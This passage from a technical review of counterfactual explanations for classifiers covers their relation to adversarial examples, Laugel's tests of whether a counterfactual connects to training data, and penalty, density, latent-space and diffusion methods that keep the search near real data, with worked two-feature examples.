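| German Credit, logistic regression | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.44–0.57 |
| German Credit, neural network | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.71–0.72 |

The two families are gradient-based methods and methods that search a latent space. Pawelczyk and colleagues give the range of the highest correlations, all between methods in the same family, as 0.90 to 1.00 and conclude that the methods are close to equivalent. The fourth column is the least surprising, because they gave both methods the same autoencoder and a similar search. For logistic regression, the derivation above implies a correlation of exactly 1 in the second and third columns, since every change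 is a multiple of w, but the measured values are 0.88 to 0.95. One likely reason is that the gradient search used Adam, an optimizer that rescales the step for each feature, so it may not follow a straight line.

### What agreement leaves open

None of these numbers shows that the classifier is wrong about the counterfactuals, which is what would make them adversarial examples in the sense that matters to an applicant. An attack algorithm returns an input whose predicted class has changed, without checking its true class. Freiesleben observes that with images the resulting error is more or less accidental.

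In the two-feature example with a weight of 5 on the irrelevant feature, DeepFool and the counterfactual search both cross the boundary at (−0.96, 0.19), where the true class is still negative. With a weight of 0, both cross it at (0, 0), and the true class just beyond that point is positive. The two methods find the same crossing point in both cases, but only the first result is an adversarial example. The high correlations could therefore mean that counterfactual methods fool the classifier, or that attacks on tabular data often produce good counterfactuals. To tell which, Pawelczyk and colleagues would have needed true labels for the changed inputs, which they did not collect.

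### Freiesleben's two criteria

Freiesleben argues that counterfactuals and adversarial examples cannot be the same thing, because a perfect classifier would have counterfactuals but no adversarial examples. If an image classifier were right about every image that has a correct answer, a search could still turn a 3 into a similar-looking 9, but no image could fool the classifier.

He defines a counterfactual as the nearest input that the classifier assigns to a different class. An adversarial example is also assigned to a different class, but it only has to lie within a chosen distance ε of the original, and the classifier must misclassify it. The argument from the perfect classifier is sound, but it doesn't cover inputs that have no true label. For example, the nearest input that such a classifier classifies as a 9 may be a blurred figure on which people disagree, so the classification is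 neither correct nor incorrect.

The true label also matters for the original input, which the definition leaves out. Suppose a lender's model refuses an applicant and approves the counterfactual:

| Would repay now | Would repay after the change | What the counterfactual is |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | A change that improves the true outcome |
| No | No | An adversarial example |
| Yes | Yes | A correct approval after a mistaken refusal |
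| Yes | No | Misclassified, but the true class has changed too |

A counterfactual can therefore leave the true class unchanged without being adversarial. In the third row, the applicant would repay either way, and the first decision was the mistake. The fourth row is adversarial under Freiesleben's definition, but not under one that requires the true class to stay the same.

Freiesleben's second criterion, tolerance for distance, is weaker, and he calls it minor. An attacker can accept a larger change and may prefer one, since examples further from the boundary tend to fool other models too. He argues that a counterfactual that is not the nearest can mislead. If it includes a change of gender that had no effect on the decision, the recipient will think that gender mattered. But preventing this only requires leaving out unnecessary changes, which the last step of Growing Spheres tries to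 do. Requiring the nearest input would also exclude the output of any method that accepts a longer distance to stay near the data, and he concedes that such outputs can still be relevant explanations.

*Countering Overfitting with Counterfactual Examples* (2025) distinguishes adversarial examples from counterfactuals by purpose, in that people create the former to harm a model and the latter to understand it. Under this distinction, the same input would change category depending on who asked for it. Freiesleben had already rejected this view because an applicant may want a counterfactual to trick the lender, and a developer may run an attack to understand the model.

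Researchers now often use methods for finding adversarial examples to find counterfactuals, and vice versa. *ATEX-CF* (2026) uses attack strategies to find counterfactuals for graph neural networks, which make predictions about connected items, because attacks are good at finding new connections that change a prediction. In *Counterfactual Training*, Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026) run a counterfactual search while they train a classifier. They treat the candidates that reach the target probability as explanations and reuse those that have not yet reached it as adversarial examples. This needs no new labels, but it can go wrong near the boundary between classes, where a small change may alter the true class.

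### Changes that mean something to people

Browne and Swift regard the search for a counterfactual explanation and the search for an adversarial example as formally equivalent, because a list of incomes and grades and a list of pixel values are mathematically the same. The difference, in their view, is in what the input features mean. "Your income was too low" is an explanation because people know what income is, while telling them that one pixel was not red enough explains nothing. They conclude that explaining image classifiers requires finding meaning in the network's hidden layers. For example, an explanation might be that a picture would have been classified as a car if a neuron that usually responds to hubcaps had been more active.

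Adversarial examples can still occur when features are meaningful, though. Freiesleben imagines an applicant who gets a loan by listing two more pets than she has. The change is easy to understand, but it does not make her more likely to repay. He also points to attacks on tabular data that deliberately alter features experts consider irrelevant.

Later image methods also weaken the claim about hidden layers. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, agree that standard gradient methods tend to produce adversarial examples on images, so they attack a low-dimensional representation of the image instead of its pixels. *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2023) passes attacks through a diffusion model, a generative model that removes noise, to filter out changes that do not belong in a natural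 image. In both cases the classifier still receives pixels, and nobody has to interpret its neurons. Browne and Swift were right that people need a change they can understand, but a change can be meaningful even if no single input feature is.

Their account does explain a case that Freiesleben's criterion misses. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of a cat as a dog, and adding invisible noise corrects the prediction. The new image is not an adversarial example, because the classifier is now right, but it is still useless as an explanation, because nobody can see what changed. A counterfactual can therefore fail either because the classifier's prediction doesn't match the true label or because the change means nothing to a person.

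### The true label of a hypothetical applicant

People can look at a changed image of a digit and say what it shows. A changed loan application describes someone who may not exist, and the right label for it is not obvious. Browne and Swift argue that loan and bail decisions have no independent truth to compare with, because the decision itself determines the outcome. That holds if the label is "approved". If the label is "repays the loan", it can be checked, though the lender only observes repayment by people who received a loan. Pawelczyk and colleagues use both kinds of label in their experiments, predicting income, which is a fact about a person, and release on bail, which is a decision. The true bail label of a hypothetical defendant could at most be what a court ought to decide.

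Even repayment does not give each application a single label, since two people with identical applications can behave differently. The lender can only estimate what share of such people would repay. If it lends whenever that share is above 70%, it is correct to approve a group in which 80% repay, even though one in five will default. Estimating the share requires data on similar applicants, which is missing for a counterfactual far from the training data. For the 25-year-old with 22 years of employment, there is no share to estimate, because no such applicant can exist. That application has no true label, so it cannot be an adversarial example by Freiesleben's definition, but it is no better as advice than an adversarial example would be.

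"Such people" is also ambiguous, since it can mean either people who already have the changed features or this applicant after making the change. The answers can differ, as with the driver who switches to a minivan. They can also differ when an applicant lies on the form. If she overstates her salary, the classifier may be right to approve the better-paid person the form describes but wrong about the applicant herself.

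Freiesleben suggests that a causal model could replace the missing label. On this view, an adversarial example starts from a correctly classified input and changes the prediction through features that do not affect the true outcome. A full causal model is hard to obtain, but partial knowledge can be enough. If the refusal was correct and the lender knows that pets have no effect on repayment, a counterfactual that changes only the number of pets must be adversarial. The lender can conclude this without finding an applicant with that many pets. For income or savings, which do affect repayment, the lender would also have to know whether the change is large enough to change whether the applicant repays.

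## Checking whether a counterfactual is connected to training data

Anyone who has the training data and can query the classifier can check whether a counterfactual is connected to real examples, even though nobody may know whether the hypothetical applicant it describes would repay a loan. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) developed two tests for this in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*. The first searches for isolated regions around an input before anyone has chosen a counterfactual method, and the second examines a finished counterfactual. Laugel's doctoral thesis, *Local Post-hoc Interpretability for Black-box Classifiers* (2020), describes both tests in more detail and applies them to more classifiers.

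### From a path to a chain of points

Laugel and colleagues call a counterfactual justified if a path that stays within its predicted class connects it to a correctly classified training example. The path can be curved and can cross regions without data. They reason that users already trust the training data and can extend this trust along the path. A physician, for example, has little use for an explanation that no existing medical case supports.

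A path has infinitely many points, but we can query a black-box classifier at only finitely many, so Laugel and colleagues replace the path with an ε-chain. This is a finite sequence of points from e to a in which each point is less than ε from the next. The counterfactual is ε-justified if the classifier assigns every point in the chain to the same class. The points between e and a do not have to come from the training data.

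Every justified counterfactual is also ε-justified, because we can place points along the path as close together as needed. But an ε-justified counterfactual may not be justified. If a strip of refusals 0.05 wide separates two regions of approval, a chain with an ε of 0.1 can cross the strip without any of its points landing there.

DBSCAN, a standard clustering algorithm, can find these chains. It takes a radius ε and a minimum number of points, minPts. When minPts is 2, two points are in the same cluster exactly when a chain of points in the sample joins them. The user can therefore scatter many points, discard those of the wrong class and cluster the rest.

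### Looking for isolated regions around an input

The first test, Local Risk Assessment, works as follows for an input x:

1. Take the training examples that the classifier correctly assigns to a different class from x, and sort them by their distance from x. Call them a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on.
2. Draw n points uniformly from the ball around x that reaches as far as a₀. Keep those that the classifier assigns to a₀'s class.
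3. Cluster these points together with a₀. The points in a₀'s cluster are justified. The others are undecided, because their path may leave the ball or lead to a different training example.
4. Draw more points from the shell between a₀ and a₁, keep those of the same class, and cluster them with a₁. Merge a new cluster with an old one if they come within ε of each other. An undecided cluster that now connects to a training example is justified, and one that has gained no points is unjustified.
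5. Continue outward, shell by shell, until no cluster is undecided. If the training examples run out first, count the remaining clusters as unjustified.

The first ball is a sensible place to look because a₀ is itself a valid and justified counterfactual. The nearest valid counterfactual can't be further away than a₀, so an exact search for it that uses the same distance always returns a point inside this ball.

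The test counts the justified points (n_J) and unjustified points (n_U) from the first ball. An input is at risk if n_U is above zero. The ratio R = n_U/(n_U + n_J) estimates how much of the other class's region in the ball is unjustified. Laugel and colleagues average both results over ten runs because the points are random.

Laugel and colleagues illustrate the test with the half-moons data, two interlocking crescents of points in a plane. They trained a random forest of three trees on 70% of the points, and it classified 98% of the rest correctly. The ball around one blue input contained a small square that the forest classified as red, although it held no red training examples. They report an R of 0.33, so the square made up about a third of the red area in the ball. HCLS, a method that looks for the highest class probability within a set distance, returned a counterfactual inside the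 square.

### Setting ε and the sample size

In the 2019 version, the user sets ε to the largest distance from any sampled point to its nearest neighbor. A single stray point can make ε so large that all the clusters merge and the test finds no isolated regions, which is one reason to run the test several times. The rule also leaves out a₀, which lies on the surface of the ball and may be more than ε from every sampled point of its class. In that case, the test starts without any justified points.

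Laugel's thesis changes the rule to use only the points of a₀'s class, including a₀. This guarantees that a₀ has a neighbor within ε, but the test can then find an isolated region only if it contains at least two sampled points. If the region contains only one, ε is at least as large as the distance from that point to the nearest point outside the region, and the test joins the two points.

A sample that is too small can miss isolated regions or make a connected region look split. Laugel recommends increasing n until R stops changing. For four inputs from the half-moons data, R varied widely between runs when n was small and leveled off as n grew.

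The thesis keeps n the same for every shell to limit memory use. If a shell has much more volume than the first ball, its points are further apart but ε stays the same, so the test can miss a connection that runs through the shell and wrongly count a region as unjustified.

### How common isolated regions are

For each of four datasets, Laugel and colleagues trained a forest of 200 trees on 70% of the data and tested every input in the remaining 30%. Two of the datasets, Iris and half-moons, are small teaching examples. The others are Boston Housing and ProPublica's data on criminal recidivism. For Boston Housing, they also trained a support vector machine with a radial kernel.

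| Data and classifier | Inputs at risk | Average R | Standard deviation of R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris, forest | 41% | 0.05% | 0.04% |
| Half-moons, forest | 37% | 7.0% | 17.1% |
| Boston, forest | 63% | 16.0% | 25.2% |
| Boston, support vector machine | 29% | 6.1% | 13.6% |
| Recidivism, forest | 81% | 26.6% | 30.8% |

The averages include inputs with no risk. Dividing the average R by the share of inputs at risk gives an average for at-risk inputs of about 19% in the half-moons data and 33% in the recidivism data.

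If the test finds every isolated region, the share of inputs at risk is an upper limit on how often a search that always finds the nearest counterfactual can return an unjustified one. For the support vector machine on Boston Housing, this limit is 29%. The actual rate may be much lower, because the main boundary is often closer to the input than any isolated region. A high share at risk can come from a single isolated region that lies near many inputs.

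The share of inputs at risk depends heavily on the type of classifier, as *Unjustified Classification Regions and Counterfactual Explanations In Machine Learning* also reports. In his thesis, Laugel compared five types on six datasets. On average, 63% of inputs were at risk with random forests, 54% with XGBoost (which adds up the scores of many trees), 46% with k-nearest neighbors, 39% with support vector machines and 29% with naive Bayes. The highest share was 93%, for both random forests and XGBoost on the German Credit data.

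Three other classifiers can't create isolated regions. Logistic regression divides the input space into just two regions. In a single decision tree, each region gets its class from the training examples inside it. A one-nearest-neighbor classifier gives each input the class of the closest training example, and every point on the straight line between them has that same class.

Overfitting partly explains why isolated regions form. On Boston Housing, R rose when Laugel allowed deeper trees in the forest or gave the support vector machine a narrower kernel. In one half-moons example, reducing the trees' maximum depth from 14 to 10 joined an isolated region to one with training examples. But a one-nearest-neighbor classifier fits its training data as closely as possible and has no isolated regions, while a three-nearest-neighbor classifier can have them.

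### Where three search methods end up

The second test, Vulnerability Evaluation, starts from a finished counterfactual and draws points from a ball around it. The ball extends to the nearest correctly classified training example of the counterfactual's class. The counterfactual is justified if it falls in the same cluster as this example. Otherwise the test widens the search in shells, as before, until it finds a connection or runs out of training examples.

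Laugel and colleagues applied this test to HCLS, Growing Spheres and LORE. LORE fits a decision tree to the classifier's predictions near the input and normally returns rules, so they modified it to return a single point. They tested only inputs with an R of at least 25%. The table gives the share of counterfactuals that were justified:

| Data and classifier | HCLS | Growing Spheres | LORE |
|---|---|---|---|
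| Iris, forest | 63% | 63% | 70% |
| Half-moons, forest | 83% | 67% | 83% |
| Boston, forest | 86% | 84% | 100% |
| Boston, support vector machine | 95% | 93% | 100% |
| Recidivism, forest | 94% | 94% | 98% |

These results do not show how often the methods fail overall. On the half-moons data, Growing Spheres returned an unjustified counterfactual for a third of the inputs where at least a quarter of the other class's region was unjustified. The failure rate across all inputs also depends on how many inputs meet this condition and how often the method fails on the rest, and the study reports neither.

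The Iris results also contradict the earlier table. Iris contains 150 flowers, so the test set had at most 45. A single flower with an R of 25% would raise the average to at least 0.56%, more than ten times the reported 0.05%. The two tables would agree if 0.05 were a fraction (5%) and one or two flowers were above the threshold. The 63% for Iris would then come from repeated runs on very few flowers.

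In the toy iris experiment with the support vector machine described earlier, Laugel and colleagues found that 17.8% of counterfactuals across all inputs were unconnected. They had deliberately chosen a setting that produced isolated regions, so we can infer little from this rate about classifiers in ordinary use.

The thesis repeats the comparison with forests on more data, again only for inputs with an R of at least 25%. On a dataset about online news popularity, the justified share fell to 30% for Growing Spheres, 46% for HCLS and 77% for LORE. On the recidivism data, Growing Spheres reached only 70%, compared with 94% in the 2019 study. The thesis trained on 90% of the data and the 2019 study on 70%, which may explain part of the difference.

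Averaged over the five datasets in the thesis, the methods whose counterfactuals were further from the input had a larger share of justified ones. Growing Spheres had an average distance of 0.90 and a justified share of 62%, HCLS 1.38 and 74%, and LORE 1.46 and about 92%. Laugel suggests that a search that stays very close to the input falls into isolated regions more easily. The three methods also differ in other ways, so distance may not be the cause.

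HCLS searches for the highest class probability, but more than half of its counterfactuals on the news data were unjustified. Some isolated regions must therefore have high predicted probabilities, so requiring a higher predicted probability will not reliably avoid them.

### What a pass leaves open

With a linear classifier, every valid counterfactual passes the test, including the one in the two-feature example that lies more than nine standard deviations from the data. The 25-year-old with 22 years of employment can also pass if a single decision tree puts this applicant in the same region as real applicants. Ruling out such counterfactuals requires also measuring their distance from the data.

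The test also fails to detect adversarial examples. Laugel and colleagues mentioned in 2019 that early experiments suggested this, and the thesis includes a larger experiment. Laugel trained a convolutional network to 99% accuracy on handwritten digits from MNIST and made 1,000 adversarial images with a standard gradient attack. The full test would have been too slow on images, so he used a simpler one. For each adversarial image, he took the class the network predicted and found the nearest training image that the network correctly assigned to that class. He then checked 10,000 points on the straight line between the two images.

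All 1,000 adversarial images passed, with every point on every line in the predicted class. This means a digit that still looks like a 3 can be connected to a real 8 if the network classifies it as an 8. Laugel concludes that the criterion can't detect adversarial examples and is not enough to define a good counterfactual. But he tried only one attack on one dataset, and unlike a distance-minimal search, that attack does not look for the smallest change that flips the class.

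The straight-line check is also a useful, quick first step for other data. If all the points on the line belong to the right class, the counterfactual is very likely justified. If some do not, a curved path may still exist, and looking for one requires the full test.

### Cost and later use

The running time of the first test grows with p·n² in the worst case, where p is the number of correctly classified training examples of the other class. Doubling the sample size n therefore roughly quadruples it. In the thesis, most inputs needed fewer than ten shells, although p was as high as several thousand. Laugel considers the running time acceptable because the test is meant for diagnosing a classifier and does not have to run for every explanation.

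A more serious obstacle is that the sample needed to cover the ball grows exponentially with the number of features. Points drawn uniformly from a ball with many dimensions also lie mostly near its surface. With ten features, only about one point in a thousand lies within half the radius of the center, and with twenty, about one in a million. The test can therefore miss isolated regions close to the input, which a search for the nearest counterfactual would find first.

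The test also works only with numerical features, because there is no continuous path between, say, two occupations. Laugel removed the categorical features from his datasets before training. A lender whose model uses occupation or marital status can't apply the test without changing the definition of "connected".

Later researchers have changed the criterion, partly to reduce computation. Rasouli and Yu (2021), in *CARE*, consider running DBSCAN for every counterfactual too slow. Their method builds clusters once with HDBSCAN, a related algorithm that sets ε automatically, and then looks up which cluster a candidate would belong to. This is fast enough to use during the search, but the lookup does not query the classifier at points between the candidate and the training data, so it can miss a strip of the other class.

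Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2019), in *Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data*, used a connectedness score to evaluate C-CHVAE, which searches a latent space. C-CHVAE scored higher than its competitors on two credit datasets. But the classifiers were linear, so every valid counterfactual would have passed under the original definition. Their version requires the two ends of the chain to have the same class, but not the points between them. They also describe connectedness as closeness to correctly classified examples. Their results are therefore evidence about distance from the data, and do not show that the other methods produced counterfactuals in isolated regions.

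The review *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* lists connectedness as a desirable property of counterfactuals, but evaluations often leave it out. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) computes seven widely used metrics. One is the average distance to the nearest training examples, and another compares the distance to the predicted class with the distance to other classes. None of them tests whether a path connects the counterfactual to a training example.

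## Keeping the search near the data

If a test shows that a counterfactual lies far from the data or is cut off from it, the applicant or auditor still needs a better one. Many methods therefore change the search itself. The simplest add a penalty to the sum that the search minimizes:

prediction loss + λ·distance + γ·penalty

The prediction loss stops falling once x' is safely in the target class. λ weights the distance, and γ weights the penalty. Several papers, including the one by Wachter and colleagues, weight the prediction loss instead of the distance. Other methods rule out certain inputs, return real examples or search among the outputs of a generative model. Which method a user can choose depends mainly on whether training data and the classifier's gradients are available.

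### Penalties from an autoencoder or a class prototype

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an input into a few numbers and then reconstructs the input from them. It usually reconstructs inputs less accurately when they don't resemble its training data. *Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) uses this in its contrastive explanation method (CEM), which adds a penalty for reconstruction error, ‖x' − AE(x')‖², where AE(x') is the reconstruction of x'.

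The two-feature example shows how large γ has to be. The data lie along the line x2 = 0, the score is x1 + 5·x2, and the search starts at (−1, 0). An ideal autoencoder would keep x1 and set x2 to zero, so the penalty is x2². With squared distance and λ = 1, the best point on the decision boundary is (−25/(26 + γ), 5/(26 + γ)).

| γ | Boundary point | Standard deviations off the line |
|---|---|---|
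| 0 | (−0.96, 0.19) | 9.6 |
| 10 | (−0.69, 0.14) | 6.9 |
| 100 | (−0.20, 0.04) | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | (−0.02, 0.005) | 0.2 |

Even a perfect autoencoder makes little difference unless γ is far larger than λ. The right value depends on how thin the data are, so a setting that works on one dataset may not work on another.

Training a good autoencoder may also be impossible. Dhurandhar and colleagues used one for only one of their three datasets, the MNIST digits. They had too few brain scans to train one, and they did without one for the procurement records because every allowed combination of values seemed reasonable.

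CEM's penalty also does not take the target class into account. Van Looveren and Klaise (2019), in *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes*, show a handwritten 5 that a search using this penalty altered until the classifier labelled it a 3. The image still looks like a 5, and an autoencoder trained on all digits reconstructs it as one. They give a similar example with house prices. If adding bedrooms alone raises a house's predicted value above £500,000, the result may resemble houses in general, but it has the floor area of a cheaper house.

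Their remedy pulls the search toward a typical member of another class:

1. Have the classifier label a sample of the training data.
2. Encode the sample and the input x with the autoencoder's first half.
3. For each class other than the predicted one, average the K encodings nearest to that of x. This average is the class prototype.
4. Choose the class with the nearest prototype.
5. Add the penalty θ‖ENC(x') − prototype‖² to the search, where ENC(x') is the encoding of x' and θ is the penalty's weight.

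Without an encoder, the search can use the k-th nearest example of a class as that class's prototype and measure the distance to it in the original features.

To check the results on MNIST, Van Looveren and Klaise trained a separate autoencoder for each digit. For each counterfactual, they divided the target-class autoencoder's reconstruction error by the original-class autoencoder's, so a value below 1 means the counterfactual resembles the target class more. The average was 1.56 without either penalty, 1.36 with the autoencoder penalty and 1.16 with prototypes. Prototypes also cut the average search time from 13 to 3 seconds. But even the best average, 1.10, was above 1, so by this measure the counterfactuals tended to resemble the original digit more.

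The prototype method suits users who can only query the classifier. Estimating a gradient from predictions takes 1,568 queries per step for an MNIST image, but the prototype penalty can replace the prediction loss, which leaves one query per step to check the class. But the penalty reaches zero only at the prototype itself, so it keeps moving x' after x' is realistic enough and changes the input more than necessary. The prototypes also depend on the classifier's own labels, so if the classifier wrongly approves a group of applicants, they can be included in the prototype for approval.

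### Paths through real examples

The safest way to obtain a realistic applicant is to take one from the records. A nearest-neighbor method returns the closest training example that the classifier assigns to the target class. *FACE* also requires a chain of similar examples that leads there:

1. Connect each training example to its neighbors. Give each connection a cost that rises with its length and falls with the density of the data around it.
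2. Remove connections that the person rules out, such as getting divorced.
3. Keep as candidates the examples that the classifier assigns to the target class with enough confidence and that lie in a dense enough region.
4. Find the cheapest path from the input to a candidate with Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm.

*FACE* needs training data, predictions and a density estimate, but no gradients. It approximates a continuous problem, and *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025) describes the cost of a continuous path as the negative log-likelihood added up along its length. The negative log-likelihood falls below zero wherever the estimated density exceeds 1, so anyone who uses this cost with Dijkstra's algorithm has to prevent that, because the algorithm requires non-negative costs.

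A connection between two examples in dense regions can still cross an empty one. *Counterfactual Explanations via Locally-guided Sequential Algorithmic Recourse* (2023) offers two checks for this. The strict one requires sufficient density at every point on the line between the examples. The looser one only requires sufficient average density along the line, so a line with a short empty stretch may still pass.

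In practice, memory limits how much data the method can use. The implementation in CARLA, a library of counterfactual methods, stores a value for every pair of examples, or about 2.4 billion values for the Adult data. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) therefore ran the implementation on a sample of the data, which makes it more likely that the best path is missing.

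A real example used as a counterfactual can be far from the input if no similar person has the desired outcome, and it may reveal someone's private record. It can also mislead, because the classifier may have approved it by mistake. A user who wants a justified counterfactual should keep only candidates whose recorded label matches the prediction.

Some case-based methods build a new example from old ones. They find a pair of similar people with different outcomes and copy onto the new applicant the features that differ between them. As with genetic searches, the result may be a combination of features that nobody has.

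### Limits on density and outliers

A penalty can lose out to the other terms in the sum, but a constraint cannot. Artelt and Hammer (2020), in *Convex Density Constraints for Computing Plausible Counterfactual Explanations*, look for the nearest x' that has the target class y' and meets

p(x' | y') ≥ δ

Here p is the density of the target class and δ is a threshold. They model the density as a mixture of Gaussians, which are bell-shaped clusters. Since this makes the search hard to solve, they replace the sum over clusters with its largest term. The sum is never smaller than this term, so a point that passes the simplified check also passes the original one. For a cluster with mean μ and covariance Σ, the constraint becomes

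(x' − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x' − μ) + c ≤ −2 log δ

This describes an ellipsoid around the cluster. The method solves the problem once per cluster and keeps the closest answer. Wielopolski, Furman and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistically Plausible Counterfactual Explanations with Normalizing Flows*, write Σ where this formula needs Σ⁻¹. Code that used their version would allow the largest departures in the directions where the data vary least.

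The nearest permitted point is usually at the limit. If the two-feature example allows x2 to be at most two standard deviations from zero, the search returns (−0.20, 0.04), which is exactly that far from the line. The threshold therefore largely determines how realistic the result is. Wielopolski and colleagues add that the user must choose the number of clusters in advance, and that the method does not support neural networks and works poorly with many features.

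DACE combines two measures. One is the Mahalanobis distance, which counts a change as large if it goes against the way the features normally vary together. It works on diagonal data, where scaling each feature separately failed, because rotating the data doesn't change the distance. But it uses a single covariance matrix, so it doesn't follow data that lie along a curve. The other measure is the local outlier factor, which compares how crowded a point's surroundings are with how crowded its neighbors' surroundings are. It is about 1 for ordinary points and higher for outliers.

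*ACE* (Guerrero and Rojas, 2025) uses the local outlier factor as a hard filter, giving outliers an infinite penalty so that they are never selected. The name stands for "Adapting sampling for Counterfactual Explanations", and the method is unrelated to the diffusion method also called ACE. It is for people who pay for each query and see only a yes-or-no answer. The method queries some starting points and fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the classifier's output and how uncertain each estimate is. It then repeatedly queries the point with the largest expected improvement and updates the estimates.

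The filter needs a sample of data for comparison, although the rest of the method can run on queries alone. An infinite penalty also gives the search no direction if all its current candidates are outliers. Guerrero and Rojas describe scores above the threshold as acceptable, which is correct only for software that reports the factor with its sign reversed. With the usual definition, the filter would keep only the outliers.

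### Searching in a latent space

A variational autoencoder is trained so that its codes roughly follow a standard normal distribution, which means that decoding an ordinary code should give a realistic input. A counterfactual method can therefore change the code z instead of the input. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, describe two such methods. In the terms used here, REVISE minimizes

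ℓ(f(g(z)), y') + λ·d(x, g(z))

where g is the decoder and ℓ the prediction loss. Diffeomorphic counterfactuals leave out the distance term and follow the gradient of ℓ until the class changes.

We can work through the second method by hand on the two-feature example. Suppose the decoder turns a code (z1, z2) into the input (z1, 0.02·z2), so that ordinary values of z2 produce the ordinary spread of x2. The score of a decoded input is then z1 + 0.1·z2.

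1. Encode the input (−1, 0) as the code (−1, 0).
2. Calculate how the score depends on the code. The gradient is (1, 0.1), compared with (1, 5) for the original features.
3. Move the code by a quarter of the gradient, to (−0.75, 0.025). The score is now about −0.75, so the class has not changed.
4. Repeat. After four steps the code is (0, 0.1) and the score is 0.01, so the search stops.
5. Decode the result, which gives (0, 0.002).

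This point is only a tenth of a standard deviation off the line. The decoder shrinks changes in x2, so they do little to help the search.

REVISE's distance term undoes this advantage. For a small λ, the objective is lowest at the valid input nearest to (−1, 0), which is again about (−0.96, 0.19). The decoder can produce this point from the code (−0.96, 9.6), although the second number would almost never exceed 4 for a real example. A thorough search will reach this point, though a short one may stop before it does. Measuring distance between codes instead of inputs avoids the problem in this example. So does using a decoder with a single latent coordinate, since it can only return points on the line.

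C-CHVAE works without gradients by trying random codes from a widening region around the input's code until the classifier changes its answer. Jiang, Leofante and colleagues (2025) object in *Synthesising Counterfactual Explanations via Label-Conditional Gaussian Mixture Variational Autoencoders* that such methods usually ignore the class labels and do not guarantee a valid result. Their method, LAPACE, trains an autoencoder that assigns several clusters of codes to each predicted class. It then draws a straight line from the input's code to each cluster center of the target class and decodes points along that line. Users can pick an early point that stays close to the original or a later one that is more typical of the target class, but they still have to check the class of the point they choose. Similar inputs get similar counterfactuals because their paths end at the same centers.

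Another drawback of all these autoencoders is that the decoded version of an applicant normally differs a little from the applicant even before the search begins, and the explanation can wrongly include this difference in the required change. A normalizing flow, which is a chain of invertible functions that turns random noise into data, avoids this problem because it can recover every input exactly. *CeFlow* (2023) gives this as a likely reason for its more stable results. However, invertibility also means that every impossible applicant has a code, so a flow keeps the search near the data only if the search stays among ordinary codes.

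Wielopolski and colleagues use a flow differently. Their method, PPCEF, searches among the original features and only uses the flow to calculate density. It minimizes

max(0.5 + ε − P(y' | x'), 0) + max(δ − p(x' | y'), 0) + λ·d(x, x')

The first term is zero once the predicted probability of the target class exceeds one half by a small margin ε, and the second is zero once the density reaches δ. The search starts at x and follows the gradient, so it needs a differentiable classifier. It also needs a small λ. On a two-moons dataset, 46% of the results were valid with a λ of 1 and 100% with a λ of 0.01. When Wielopolski and colleagues replaced the first term with the usual cross-entropy loss, which keeps falling as confidence rises, the sum of absolute changes on this dataset about doubled.

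They set δ to the median density of the training data, so about half of the real examples would fail the test. Furman, Wielopolski and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Perspectives*, use the first quartile, so about a quarter would fail. The density term as printed also barely guides the search far from the data. At 9.6 standard deviations from a Gaussian's center, the density is about 10⁻²⁰ of its peak, and moving x' hardly changes it. Comparing the logarithms of p and δ solves this.

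### Guiding the search with a diffusion model

A diffusion model generates an image by starting with noise and removing it a little at a time. It can also filter the changes made in a counterfactual search, because denoising tends to remove faint patterns that real images do not contain.

Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, describe a search of this kind:

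1. Add noise to the current image.
2. Run the denoising steps to get a clean image.
3. Classify the clean image and trace the gradient of the score back through all the denoising steps.
4. Move the current image a small step along this gradient.
5. Reset regions to their original pixels where the change is not needed.
6. Classify the new image with the original classifier. Stop if it has the target class, and otherwise return to step 1.

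The two-feature example shows what step 3 does to the gradient. Suppose x1 and x2 are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.02. If the added noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the best denoiser keeps 99% of a change in x1 but only 3.8% of a change in x2. The gradient shrinks from (1, 5) to (0.99, 0.19), and following it leads to about (−0.49, 0.10), which is still 4.9 standard deviations off the line. With a noise level of 0.5, the search ends at about (−0.05, 0.01), only half a standard deviation off. More noise filters out more of the change in x2, but the denoiser also removes a fifth of any change in x1. With comparable noise in a photograph, the model starts to replace real details of the person or scene.

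The methods differ mainly in when they add noise. The diffusion-based ACE, short for "Adversarial Counterfactual Explanations", adds the same level of noise at every step. It resets unneeded changes only once, at the end, which can undo the change of class. DVCE, DiME and FastDiME add noise once, at the start, and use the classifier to guide the noisy image while the diffusion model cleans it. Unlike DiME, ACE and FastDiME explicitly limit the changed area. All four methods need a suitable diffusion model, the classifier's gradients and a lot of computation. According to Bender and colleagues, diffusion methods that work without the classifier's gradients, such as TIME, perform worse.

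### Why a generative model is no guarantee

A generative model learns only from its training data. If that data contains few older applicants, the decoder may reconstruct a 70-year-old as someone younger, and the search will miss any good counterfactual that the decoder cannot generate. Zaher and colleagues acknowledge that no method of this type can fully repair a latent space that represents the data badly.

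A powerful generative model has the opposite problem, because it can also produce the small changes that fool the classifier. In the two-feature example, adding a second latent coordinate was enough to allow such changes. Zaher and colleagues ran REVISE with StyleGAN2, a model that generates detailed photographs, and judged every REVISE image they printed to be an adversarial example. However, REVISE was originally designed for tabular data.

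Even a perfect generative model would not be enough, because the classifier can be wrong about realistic inputs. An on-manifold adversarial example is a realistic input, produced by a small change along the data manifold, that the classifier assigns to the wrong class. Suppose one training example at x1 = −0.7 has the wrong label, and the classifier has learned to predict the positive class for x1 between −0.72 and −0.68. A search that moves along the data line in small steps from −1 will stop at −0.72, far short of the true boundary at 0. A density test will not flag this point, since it is on the line among many real examples. The connection test can also pass it, because the mislabeled example counts as correctly classified.

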